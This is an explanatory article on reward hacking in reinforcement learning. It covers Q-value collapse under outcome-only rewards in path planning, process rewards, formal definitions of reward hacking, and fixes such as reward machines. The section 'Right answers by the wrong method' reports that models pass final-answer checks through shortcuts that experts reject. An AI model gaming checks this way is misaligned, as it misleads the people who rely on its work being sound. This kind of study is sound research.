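# Reward hacking in Q-learning with outcome-only rewards, and how process rewards prevent it

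## Q-learning, outcome rewards and process rewards

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The algorithm keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action available in each situation, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning became known for its use in game playing. It is still rarely used on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

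In many reasoning tasks, a program can check the final answer quickly, but the steps that led to it are much harder to check. It is easier to reward the agent once, at the end, if the answer passes. An agent trained this way can learn habits that the check doesn't detect, such as taking invalid steps that happen to lead to a correct answer. The usual remedy is to reward individual steps. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) shows that, on a simplified path-planning task, Q-learning with only a final success signal produces biased estimates, and that step rewards remove the bias.

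### Reasoning as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning requires a problem to be framed as a series of choices. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) frames grade-school mathematics this way. The *state* is the problem plus the steps written so far, the *action* is the language model's next step, and the *episode*, or attempt, ends when the model writes an answer. The designer chooses how big a step should be. In the path-planning task of Wang and colleagues, the state is the starting node, the target node and the nodes visited so far, and each action adds one node.

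A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. To compare policies, we need to add up rewards that arrive at different times. We do this with a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now. An agent with γ below 1 therefore prefers shorter routes to a reward, other things being equal. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's value.

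The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values can simply take the action with the highest Q-value in its current state, without planning ahead.

### The update

The agent starts with arbitrary Q-values, often all zero, and corrects them after every action with the rule

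Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state it led to, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is a new estimate of the action's value. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate.

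Suppose a solution takes three steps and earns a reward of 1 at the end, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first attempt the first two steps earn nothing and lead to states whose values are all zero, so their own values stay at zero. The last step earns the reward, and because the episode is over there is no next state to add:

0 + 0.5[1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.5

On the second attempt the agent takes the same three steps. The second step again earns nothing, but it now leads to a state in which one action has the value 0.5:

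0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225

The first step has to wait for the third attempt. If the agent keeps repeating this solution, the values develop as follows.

| | First step | Second step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| After attempt 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After attempt 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After attempt 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The second step never earns a reward of its own, so its value comes entirely from the estimate for the next step. Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. The alternative is to wait until each attempt ends and average the total rewards received. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn during an attempt, but it passes errors in later estimates back to earlier ones along with the reward.

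The update rule uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if the agent takes a different one, so a step can gain value in an attempt that fails. Suppose that on the fourth attempt the agent takes the usual first two steps, then explores by trying a hopeless third step and fails. The second step's value still rises from 0.45 to about 0.62, because the best action in the next state is worth 0.875. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the action actually taken and would have cut the value to 0.225.

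This is why Q-learning can learn *off-policy*, meaning from attempts that some other policy produced, such as an older version of the model or a human expert. Wang and colleagues point out that this matters in practice because engineers often generate attempts with a compressed copy of the model, which is strictly speaking a different policy. Taking the maximum also makes the values drift upwards. If ten actions are all truly worth zero and their estimates scatter around zero, the highest estimate will usually be positive. Double Q-learning, a variant that keeps two separate sets of estimates, reduces this drift.

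Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct Q-values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and it must store the values in a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The result also holds for γ = 1 if every episode is certain to end eventually. They warn that the algorithm may not converge correctly if the values are stored in other ways.

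There are far too many possible texts for a language model to keep such a table, so it has to use a neural network, in which correcting the value of one state also changes the values of others. Wang and colleagues use the model's *logits* as Q-values. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Training then reduces the squared difference between the logit of the chosen node and the sum of the reward and the highest logit at the next position, without discounting. Few others have taken this approach. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the size of the action space, which makes it infeasible to evaluate every possible output.

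Most reinforcement learning on language models uses *policy gradients* instead. The model produces an attempt and receives a reward for it, and training directly raises the probability of the actions in well-rewarded attempts. The plain version needs no Q-values and does no bootstrapping. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular refinement, samples several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every step of a successful attempt is reinforced equally, including bad steps. Q-learning can also credit a bad step, but it does so through the chain of estimates described above, so a finding about one algorithm may not hold for the other.

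### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

Suppose a model is asked how many boxes of 6 eggs a baker can fill after starting with 4 trays of 12 eggs and breaking 5 eggs. The model writes three steps: 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 5 = 44, then 44 ÷ 6 gives 7 full boxes. The second step is wrong, since 43 eggs remain, but 43 eggs also fill 7 boxes, so the final answer is right.

An *outcome reward* is given once, at the end of an attempt, for passing a final check. If the check compares the answer with 7, this attempt earns 1, the same as a flawless one. A *process reward* is a reward or penalty for a single intermediate step. A rule that subtracts 1 for every false calculation would give these three steps 0, −1 and 0. With both rewards, this attempt earns a total of 0 and a flawless solution earns 1.

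An outcome reward is given once, at the end, however much the final check covers. The check on the eggs covers only the answer. The outcome reward of Wang and colleagues is 1 only if every move on the path was legal, but it is still given once, on arrival at the target.

In arithmetic, a rule can check each calculation. Where no rule can check the steps, a designer can train a *process reward model* (PRM) to score them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common form, in which the PRM takes the problem and the steps so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. Designers can use that number as a reward during reinforcement learning, or to rank finished answers without further training the model that wrote them.

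What the number means depends on the labels behind it. Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model, both of which score every step. For the outcome-supervised kind, the label on each step records whether the final answer turned out right. For the PRM, it records whether all the steps so far are correct, which human annotators judged by marking the first major mistake. The egg solution comes out like this:

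| Step | Outcome reward | Process reward from a rule | Outcome-supervised label | PRM label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 | 0 | 0 | correct | correct |
| 48 − 5 = 44 | 0 | −1 | correct | incorrect |
| 44 ÷ 6 gives 7 boxes | 1 | 0 | correct | incorrect |

The rule and the PRM label differ in the last row. The third calculation is correct on its own, so the rule accepts it, but it uses a false number, so the PRM label stays at "incorrect".

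Uesato and colleagues measured how often models reach right answers through wrong steps. Their measure, the *trace error*, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one incorrect step. In their main comparison, the trace error was 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final-answer correctness and 3.8% for their best process-based method. They used expert iteration, which samples many candidates, keeps the best by some criterion and trains the model to imitate them, so these are not results about Q-learning.

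That comparison mixes several changes, though. The 12.4% model started from a prompt with a few worked examples, whereas the 3.8% model started from one already trained on human-written solutions. When final-answer training began from that second starting point, trace error was 12.1% if a majority vote picked the answer and only 3.7% if an outcome-supervised reward model picked it. The ratings are also noisy: the 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both raters had to flag an error and rises to 22.8% if only one did. So final-answer training does not always lead to bad reasoning. In the low-error runs, information about the steps seems to have come from the human solutions or the reward model. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the outcome-supervised reward model's scores agreed better with the step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on.

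### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining more of the measured reward while doing worse at the intended task. The standard example is a boat-racing game in which the agent steered in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is what the agent optimises. Writing J for the total reward that a policy can expect, the pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

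J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so this pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. The egg problem has the same kind of reversal as the attic-only proxy. If the true reward requires a right answer reached by valid steps, a model that is right 95% of the time through sloppy arithmetic scores higher on the answer check, but lower on the true reward, than one that is right 90% of the time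 through sound arithmetic.

The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Almost no practical reward meets either condition. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that this is too restrictive to be useful, and proposed starting from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind.

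Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy lowers the true reward below what the base policy achieved. For example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they normally do. Training on speed counts as reward hacking only if it leaves commuters worse off than ordinary driving did.

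Both definitions require the measured reward to differ from the intended one. If the final check accepts exactly the attempts its designer would accept, no policy can increase the measured reward while decreasing the intended one. Even then, an agent can finish training with the same Q-value for an illegal move as for a legal one.

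## What Q-learning learns from an outcome reward alone

This happens in a task where the model has to find a path through a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links called edges. The model receives a starting node and a target node and has to write out a path between them, one node at a time. Wang and colleagues chose this task because many planning problems have the same structure. For instance, a model that uses software tools has to call them in an order that respects their dependencies, and a mathematical proof is a path through theorems that depend on one another.

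Each node is one token. A route from A to T through B is written "A T A B T", where the first two tokens are the start and the target, and the rest is the path. The model can output any node at any point, even if no edge leads there from the current node, much as a model writing a proof can write a line that doesn't follow from the previous one.

The agent gets an outcome reward of 1 for the move that reaches the target, but only if the path contains no illegal jumps. All earlier moves earn 0. Theorem 5.1 in the paper implies that, under certain assumptions, the Q-values still cannot converge to values that separate illegal jumps from legal moves, except on the final move to the target.

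### Why the current node drops out

The main assumption is that the model's scores for the next node depend on only two things, the target and the current node. Earlier nodes on the path make no difference. That is reasonable as far as route-finding goes, because the ways of getting from B to T are the same however one came to B. Wang and colleagues also looked at attention weights, which show how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. By the end of Q-learning, more than 95% of the weight was on the target, and the model has a separate connection that carries information about the current node. (These were models trained with process rewards, so the evidence for outcome-only training is indirect.)

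However, the reward depends on earlier nodes. A move from B to T earns 1 if the path up to B was legal and 0 if it wasn't, but the model cannot score the move differently in the two cases.

To see what follows, fix one target, T. Write Q(j→k) for the Q-value of moving from node j to node k, and V(k) for the highest Q-value among all the moves available at k. The values stop changing, on average, when each one equals the average of its new estimates:

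Q(j→k) = average reward for the move + V(k)

If k is not the target, the reward for the move is always 0, which leaves

Q(j→k) = V(k)

The node j appears only on the left side of the equation. The value of moving to k is the best value available from k, so it is the same from every node, and an illegal jump from a node with no edge to k is not penalized.

If k is the target T, the path ends and there is no next value to add, so the Q-value of the final move is p(j), the share of paths arriving at T from j that were valid. This share is 0 if there is no edge from j to T.

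So far, moves to different nodes could still have different values. They turn out not to, because the model may name any node. Take the non-target node with the highest V, call it m, and call its value c. From any node j the model can name m, and Q(j→m) = V(m) = c, so V(j) is at least c. It can't be more than c either, because c was the highest. Every non-target node therefore has V = c, and every move to a non-target node has the Q-value c. (The published proof expands the maximum one step further instead, and arrives at the same result.)

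Under Theorem 5.1, all moves to non-target nodes have the same value for a given target, whether they are legal or illegal and whether they lead towards the target or into a dead end. Wang and colleagues describe this result more broadly, as all the scores collapsing to one constant, but the theorem doesn't cover moves to the target itself, which can still have different values.

The theorem also assumes that training keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node (*persistent exploration*), and that it has a stable point, meaning a set of values at which the average update is zero. The theorem describes such points but does not prove that training reaches one. The paper proves convergence only for process rewards.

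The convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan does not apply here because it assumes a separate table entry for each state, whereas this model in effect keeps one entry for all paths that end at the same node.

### An example with four nodes

This example follows from the equations above but is not in the paper. The graph has edges A→B, B→T and A→D. The only valid path from A to T is A, B, T. Node D is a dead end.

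Suppose all values start at zero and 60% of the paths that reach T from B are valid. The other 40%, such as A, D, B, T, contain an illegal jump. In reality the valid share changes as the agent learns, but we first hold it at 0.6 for simplicity. In each round, we calculate a new estimate of every value from the previous round's values.

| Move | Is there an edge? | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and after |
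|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B→T | yes | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A→B | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D→B | no | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A→D | yes, to a dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A→T | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, only the final move gains value. In round 2, that value passes back to every move that leads to B. The agent would then choose correctly at A, where moving to B is worth 0.6 and moving to D is worth 0. But the illegal jump D→B is also worth 0.6 now, because Q-learning updates its value using only the value of the best move at B. In round 3, moving from A to D becomes worth as much as moving to B, because the best move at D is now worth 0.6.

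A→B and A→D are both worth 0.6. If the values could depend on the whole path so far, A→B would be worth 1 and A→D would be worth 0. The moves to A, B and D that the table leaves out, such as B→A and B→D, also end up at 0.6, so the correct final move at B is only tied with pointless ones. D→T stays at 0 because no edge leads from D to T.

The path A, D, B, T includes an illegal jump from D to B, so it is invalid and earns no reward. Under the update rule, the jump's new estimate is the best value at B, which is 0.6, and the new estimate for A→D is the best value at D. The missing reward lowers only the value of the last move, B→T, even though that move was legal.

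This happens because the values don't record whether the path has been legal so far, and the maximum covers every node in the graph, including those that no edge leads to. If the maximum covered only legal moves, D would contribute no value and the value of A→D would stay at 0.

An agent that never tried an illegal move out of D would leave those moves at their starting value of zero, and would correctly go on treating D as worthless. D gains value because the agent tries every move, which is normally what guarantees that Q-learning finds the right answer. This can be slow, however. Wang and colleagues show that random exploration satisfies their condition by putting a lower bound on how often the agent makes any particular pair of moves. With 100 nodes and an exploration rate of 10%, that bound is about one in a million attempts at a given target. The true rate may be much higher, but the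 theorem doesn't include an estimate of how long the collapse should take.

### Why the values don't recover

A tie can do harm even though the agent would still sometimes choose well. The figure of 0.6 depended on how the agent behaves, and an agent that cannot tell the moves apart behaves worse.

Suppose the model always starts at A and picks at random among the tied moves, which can include staying on its current node. At A, the moves to A, B and D are tied. At B, four moves are tied, because the final move to T is tied as well. The chance of taking the valid path is therefore 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8%. If there is no limit on length, every path eventually reaches T from B, so the share of valid arrivals falls from 60% to about 8%, and the value of B→T falls towards 0.08.

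The other values don't fall with the value of the final move to T. A→B is worth as much as the best move at B, which is B→A, still at 0.6. B→A is in turn worth as much as the best move at A, which is also at 0.6. The values keep each other at 0.6 even though no reward supports them. The final move to T now ranks below the moves to A, B and D, so an agent that takes the highest-valued move wanders until it hits the length limit, without ever finishing.

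The equations allow this because there is no discounting. If every move to a non-target node is worth c, the best value at each such node is also c, as long as no final move is worth more than c. The equation then becomes c = c, which any large enough number satisfies. In the example, 0.6 works, and so would 1 or 50, although no path can earn more than 1. The final values depend on where they start and on what happens during training. This matters for a language model, whose scores don't start at zero. The maximum also tends to pick out overestimates, which makes the problem worse because nothing in the equation lowers an inflated constant.

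Discounting would remove this circularity. With γ = 0.9, the constant would have to equal 0.9 times itself, which is only possible at zero. In the four-node graph with the share of valid arrivals held at 0.6, A→B would then be worth 0.54 and A→D about 0.49. The agent would choose correctly at A, but because the route through B is shorter, not because it is legal. If an extra node C were added between A and B, making the valid path A, C, B, T, the agent would prefer the illegal jump A→B, worth 0.54, to the legal move A→C, worth about 0.49.

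Training on paths from a fixed older model would prevent the agent's own behaviour from lowering the share of valid arrivals. But the theorem would still apply as long as those paths cover every combination of moves, so the values of A→B and A→D would still be tied, though at a higher number.

### The collapse in practice

Wang and colleagues tested this on a random graph with 100 nodes, in which each possible edge had a 15% chance of being included. They used a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and trained it on about 20% of the start-target pairs for which a path exists. They first trained it to imitate valid paths, ten for each training pair, which produced the *base model*. They then continued with reinforcement learning on the same pairs and tested on the remaining 80%.

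Q-learning with only the outcome reward fell to near-zero accuracy on both the training and test pairs. Training started from the base model, so the model lost the ability to find paths it had already practised. Q-learning with process rewards did not collapse, so the problem comes from combining Q-learning with the outcome-only reward.

Near-zero accuracy is roughly what we would expect if the scores are tied. On average, a node in this graph has edges to at most about 15 of the other 99 nodes, so a model choosing at random would make two legal moves in a row about 2% of the time, and even then it might not reach the target.

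This result does not quite confirm the theorem, because the theorem is about the scores and the published result for outcome-only training is an accuracy figure. Wang and colleagues show how the individual scores develop only for a model trained with process rewards. Near-zero accuracy could come from exact ties, from a final move that ranks too low (as in the four-node example) or from training that never settled. The experiment also covers only one small model on one kind of graph. The derivation is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the size of the graph, but the experiment shows that the predicted failure also occurs in actual training.

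### Why policy gradients cope with the same reward

In the same experiment, a plain policy gradient with an outcome reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, so the reward contains enough information to learn the task.

This happens because the two algorithms treat failed attempts differently. The policy gradient multiplies the update for each attempt by its reward, so an attempt with reward 0 has no effect, and one with reward 1 raises the probability of every move on its path. Wang and colleagues point out that this is the same as imitation training on the model's own valid paths (Theorem 4.1). In the four-node graph, the path A, D, B, T has no effect on training, and the path A, B, T becomes an example to imitate. The policy gradient doesn't need to estimate the value of B, so it can't pass that value back to an illegal jump.

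Illegal moves then lose out because probabilities must add up to 1. Let N be the number of successful paths in a batch that pass through a certain node on the way to a certain target, N(k) the number of those that go on to node k, and q(k) the probability that the model currently gives to k. The update changes the score of k in proportion to

N(k) − q(k) × N

Suppose the model at A gives B and D a probability of 0.5 each, and ten paths succeed. All ten went through B, since no valid path goes through D. B's score changes in proportion to 10 − 5 = 5, and D's in proportion to 0 − 5 = −5. The score of a move that never appears on a valid path can only fall, and the probability of an invalid path on the training pairs tends to zero (Theorem 4.2). If no path succeeds, these changes are all zero and the model learns nothing, so the method needs a base model that sometimes gets the task right.

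It also needs a check that covers the whole path. Copying successful attempts is safe in this task because they contain no illegal moves. If the check covered only the last node, the policy gradient would copy illegal jumps as readily as legal ones, just as it would reinforce the false subtraction in the egg problem.

Further imitation training on the original paths steadily lowered accuracy on the test pairs, whereas training with policy gradients raised it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Imitation training reproduces how often each next node occurs in a fixed set of paths, but a model that generates its own attempts can find valid paths outside that set.

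Training made the model's correct paths less diverse. Across 100 sampled attempts for each pair, the number of distinct correct paths kept falling, even after training accuracy had reached 100%, until the model produced a single path per pair. Once diversity had shrunk, further training also lowered accuracy on the test pairs.

This follows from the same formula. Suppose a node has two equally good next moves, each with a probability of 0.5, and of ten successful paths, six happen to take the first move and four take the second. The first move's score changes in proportion to 6 − 5 = 1 and the second's in proportion to 4 − 5 = −1. The probabilities might now be 0.55 and 0.45. In the next batch, the expected split is 5.5 to 4.5, so the expected change is zero and nothing pushes the model back towards an even split. Chance keeps shifting the probabilities, but the shifts get smaller as one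 move approaches 100% and stop when it gets there. The model therefore drifts into favouring one move and tends to stay there. By Theorem 4.3, once the invalid moves are gone, the expected distance between the model's choices and an even spread over the valid moves never decreases from one update to the next.

A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from the base model, with a weight λ. Wang and colleagues prove that training then settles where the probability of each move is proportional to

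(its probability in the base model) × exp(p/λ)

where p is the chance that the move belongs to a valid path. Two moves that are equally good keep the ratio they had in the base model, so neither crowds out the other. But bad moves also survive. Say the base model gives 80% to a move that always works out and 20% to one that never does. With λ = 1, the bad move still has a probability of about 8% after training. With λ = 0.1 it is about 0.001%. In the experiments, stronger penalties likewise gave more diverse paths and lower training accuracy. When training included start-target pairs that the base model had not seen, a very light penalty of λ = 0.0001 gave the best balance. With no penalty at all, the model gradually forgot pairs it had learned earlier.

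These results apply to the plain policy gradient. The paper shows that PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used refinement, has the same gradient if one removes its limit on the size of each update. GRPO differs more because it compares each attempt with the group's average. When an attempt fails while others succeed, GRPO makes the moves in that attempt less likely, so training is no longer the same as copying the successes.

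### Reward hacking or Q-value bias?

The paper's name for the Q-learning failure has changed between versions. The September 2025 version concluded that relying on the outcome reward alone "can cause reward hacking", while the same sentence in the March 2026 version has "can cause Q-value bias". The abstract and introduction of the March version still refer to reward hacking, but the abstract on the website of ICLR 2026, the conference that accepted the paper, uses "Q-value bias". Neither version explains the change.

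The new name fits better. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as raising the reward while doing worse at the intended task. That cannot happen here, because the outcome reward is given for a valid path to the target, which is exactly the intended task. The collapsed model did badly on both the reward and the task.

The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues comes a little closer to fitting this case, because it compares the trained model with a base policy, and accuracy did fall below that of the base model. But they meant a model that raises the proxy and does harm in the process. Here the measured reward fell too, because training failed to optimise it.

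The old name, reward hacking, has some justification if we treat the agent's own Q-values as the proxy, but then almost any badly wrong value estimate would count as reward hacking, including ordinary errors that longer training would correct. The collapsed model resembles reward hacking in that the agent is in a sense maximising its Q-values by following them, while a high Q-value no longer goes with a high chance of success.

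A small change to the reward would produce actual reward hacking. If the agent earned 1 for reaching T by any path, it could jump illegally from A straight to T and collect the full reward. A designer could fix that by making the final check stricter, but this wouldn't help the collapsed model, because its final check already rejects every path with an illegal move.

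## Finding out whether the check or the learner is at fault

When a trained agent takes invalid steps, the final check or the way the agent learns may be at fault. A *faulty check* accepts attempts that its designers would reject. With a *faulty learner*, the check is correct, but the agent's value estimates cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones.

If the check is faulty, better learning makes the problem worse. In the four-node graph with edges A→B, B→T and A→D, suppose that any path to T earns 1 and that γ is 0.9. The illegal jump from A straight to T is worth 1, while the legal move to B is worth 0.9 because its reward comes a step later. These are the correct Q-values for that reward. A half-trained agent might still sometimes take the legal route, but a perfectly trained one jumps every time. A bigger network or better exploration would only make the exploit more reliable, so the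 fix has to change the reward.

In the collapsed path-planning model, by contrast, the policy that maximizes the reward is already the one the designer wants, so the fix must change the learner.

The measured reward is high when an agent exploits a faulty check and low when the learner's value estimates have collapsed. This is only a first hint, because a learner can be partly wrong and both faults can occur together.

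### Right answers by the wrong method

A faulty check is easy to overlook because the training figures look good. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined good scores on science benchmarks that grade only the final answer. They looked for what they call *solution hacking*, where a model gets the right answer but replaces the essential step with a shortcut that experts would not accept.

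In one example, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. In another, it had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content of 81%. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that its metal content matched, but never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

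Whether this is an exploit depends on what the designer wants. A designer who only needs the six primes can accept the search. The answer check is faulty only if the problem is meant to test or train the derivation. Ren and colleagues therefore did not ban any technique outright. Trying out candidates is fine if it is an accepted method for the problem and the solution rules out the alternatives.

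The researchers collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The prompt did not mention shortcuts. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions blind, and the researchers used these labels to calibrate a panel of three language models, which then judged the whole collection by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions, and the panel did not see the reference answers.

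The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this rise comes from the choice of models, since only the strongest ones attempted the textbook problems. For the strongest current version of each model family alone, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

GPT-4.1, an older and much weaker model, used a shortcut for 44.1% of its correct answers to the harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, at 8.2%. Excluding shortcut answers can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 48.1%, just ahead of Kimi-K3 at 46.9%, but Kimi-K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0% once those answers were excluded.

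The panel agreed with the experts on about 75% of the labelled solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, but these two figures alone don't show that, because false alarms can outnumber misses when shortcuts are rare. They have better evidence from an earlier version of the judge. When they corrected its rates for its errors and for how they had drawn the sample, the estimates rose in all three subjects, in mathematics from 31% to about 37%.

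Three of the models also received instructions not to use shortcuts and were allowed to give up instead. Under the strictest instruction, the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, and the models mostly had no proper derivation to replace them with.

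Checking each step for errors does not reliably find these shortcuts, because a numerical search can be free of mistakes. An automatic step checker flagged about 85% of the shortcut solutions, but also 53% of the honest ones, usually for small slips. A process reward for error-free steps could therefore leave this kind of exploit in place and penalise honest work.

The study tested only models that were already trained, so it doesn't establish where the habit comes from. Ren and colleagues conjecture that it comes from reinforcement learning on final answers. Under that reward, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation, and guessing is always better than giving up. They note that testing this would require a controlled training experiment.

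Their comparison of successive model versions doesn't settle it either. On a shared set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. If training on final answers always made the habit worse, we might expect newer models to take shortcuts more often. But stronger models also get stuck less often, so they have less need to guess.

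### Repairing the learner without a process reward

In the collapsed path-planning model, the reward depends on whether the path so far is legal, but the Q-values depend only on the target and the current node. One way to fix this is to keep the outcome reward unchanged and add a flag to the state that is "valid" until the first illegal move and "broken" from then on.

Node B now counts as two states, "valid" if the agent came by A→B and "broken" if it came by A→D→B. A legal move on a valid path takes its value from the next node's "valid" state, and an illegal move takes its value from the next node's "broken" state. Broken paths never earn a reward, so if all values start at zero, the values of broken states stay at zero.

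Here are the four-node values again, next to the earlier ones. (The new column is a calculation from the update rule and does not come from the paper by Wang and colleagues.)

| Move | Path before the move | Value without the flag | Value with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| B→T | valid | 0.6 | 1 |
| B→T | broken | 0.6 | 0 |
| A→B | valid | 0.6 | 1 |
| A→D | valid | 0.6 | 0 |
| D→B | valid | 0.6 | 0 |
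| A→T | valid | 0 | 0 |

The values settle after two rounds, with B→T reaching 1 in the first and A→B in the second. The old value of 0.6 for B→T averaged the 60% of arrivals that earned 1 and the 40% that earned 0. The flag separates the two groups, so the value no longer depends on how often the agent breaks the rules. D now correctly has no value, because every move out of D breaks the path.

The flag is not enough if the broken states start with values of 5 instead of 0. Without discounting, these states are updated toward each other's values and stay at 5. The agent would then choose to break the path and wander. Discounting fixes this, and so does a limit on the path length if the state includes the number of steps left.

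The flag also requires as much information as a process reward, since both need a program that can tell whether each move is legal. But the flag is more useful for finding the cause, because it adds to the state without changing the reward. If the agent improves with the flag, the state was missing something. A process reward could also make the agent improve, but the cause would be harder to identify because the reward has changed.

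The flag is a simple *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues developed in *Reward Machines* (2020). A reward machine has a few internal states and switches between them when certain events occur. The reward depends on the machine's current state, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each combination of its own situation and that state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine keeps just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one, so standard algorithms work again.

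That paper's example is a mining task in which the final reward is 1 for collecting gold and 1.1 for collecting platinum. Predicting the reward requires knowing what the agent has collected as well as its location. The original machines output fixed numbers, so they can't represent a noisy reward. The stochastic version outputs probability distributions instead, which would suit a final check that is sometimes wrong.

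For path planning, the machine needs only one event, an illegal move. In written reasoning, the matching event is an invalid step, which often cannot be detected automatically. The labels that Uesato and colleagues collected for their process reward model record whether all the steps so far are correct, so they are in effect this flag set by hand.

### Does the collapse appear in large language models?

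When a language model writes out a solution, its state is the prompt and all the text so far. Each new token makes the text longer, so a state never recurs. Two different texts also never lead to the same state, so the possible texts form a tree.

The two mechanisms behind the collapse need not arise when the states form a tree. "A B" and "A D B" are different states, so the final move to T can be worth 1 after one and 0 after the other without any flag. The values also can't sustain each other in a cycle, because each depends only on the values of longer texts and every text ends.

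*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary Q-learning on a small tree of this kind. The agent wrote three letters, and four particular strings earned a reward of 1 at the end. With a separate value for every partial string, Q-learning learned to write one of the four every time. So Q-learning can learn from an outcome reward alone if the state contains the whole history.

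A large model can't store a separate value for every text, and it almost never sees the same long text twice. It has to generalize from similar texts, so it can assign similar values to texts that a table would keep separate. Even when the history is in the input, the network may not use it. Wang and colleagues' small model received the whole path as input, but after training with process rewards, nearly all its attention was on the target.

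Three methods train Q-values or similar quantities in larger language models, treating the full text as the state and giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. None of them uses the plain Q-learning that collapsed, so it matters how each one passes the reward back to earlier states.

**Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM).** Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use the model's logits as Q-values, as Wang and colleagues did. They also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, with a weight β. Instead of correcting each step separately, they add up the errors of all the steps in an attempt and square the total. Most of the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the loss

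[V(start) + log(π(attempt)/π_ref(attempt)) − r/β]²

V(start) is the model's estimate for the question as a whole, r is the outcome reward, and the logarithm measures how much more likely the attempt is under the trained model than under the reference model. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.002, so r/β is 500 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right and a wrong attempt at the same question have the same V(start), so the loss is zero for both only if the logarithm is 500 higher for the right one.

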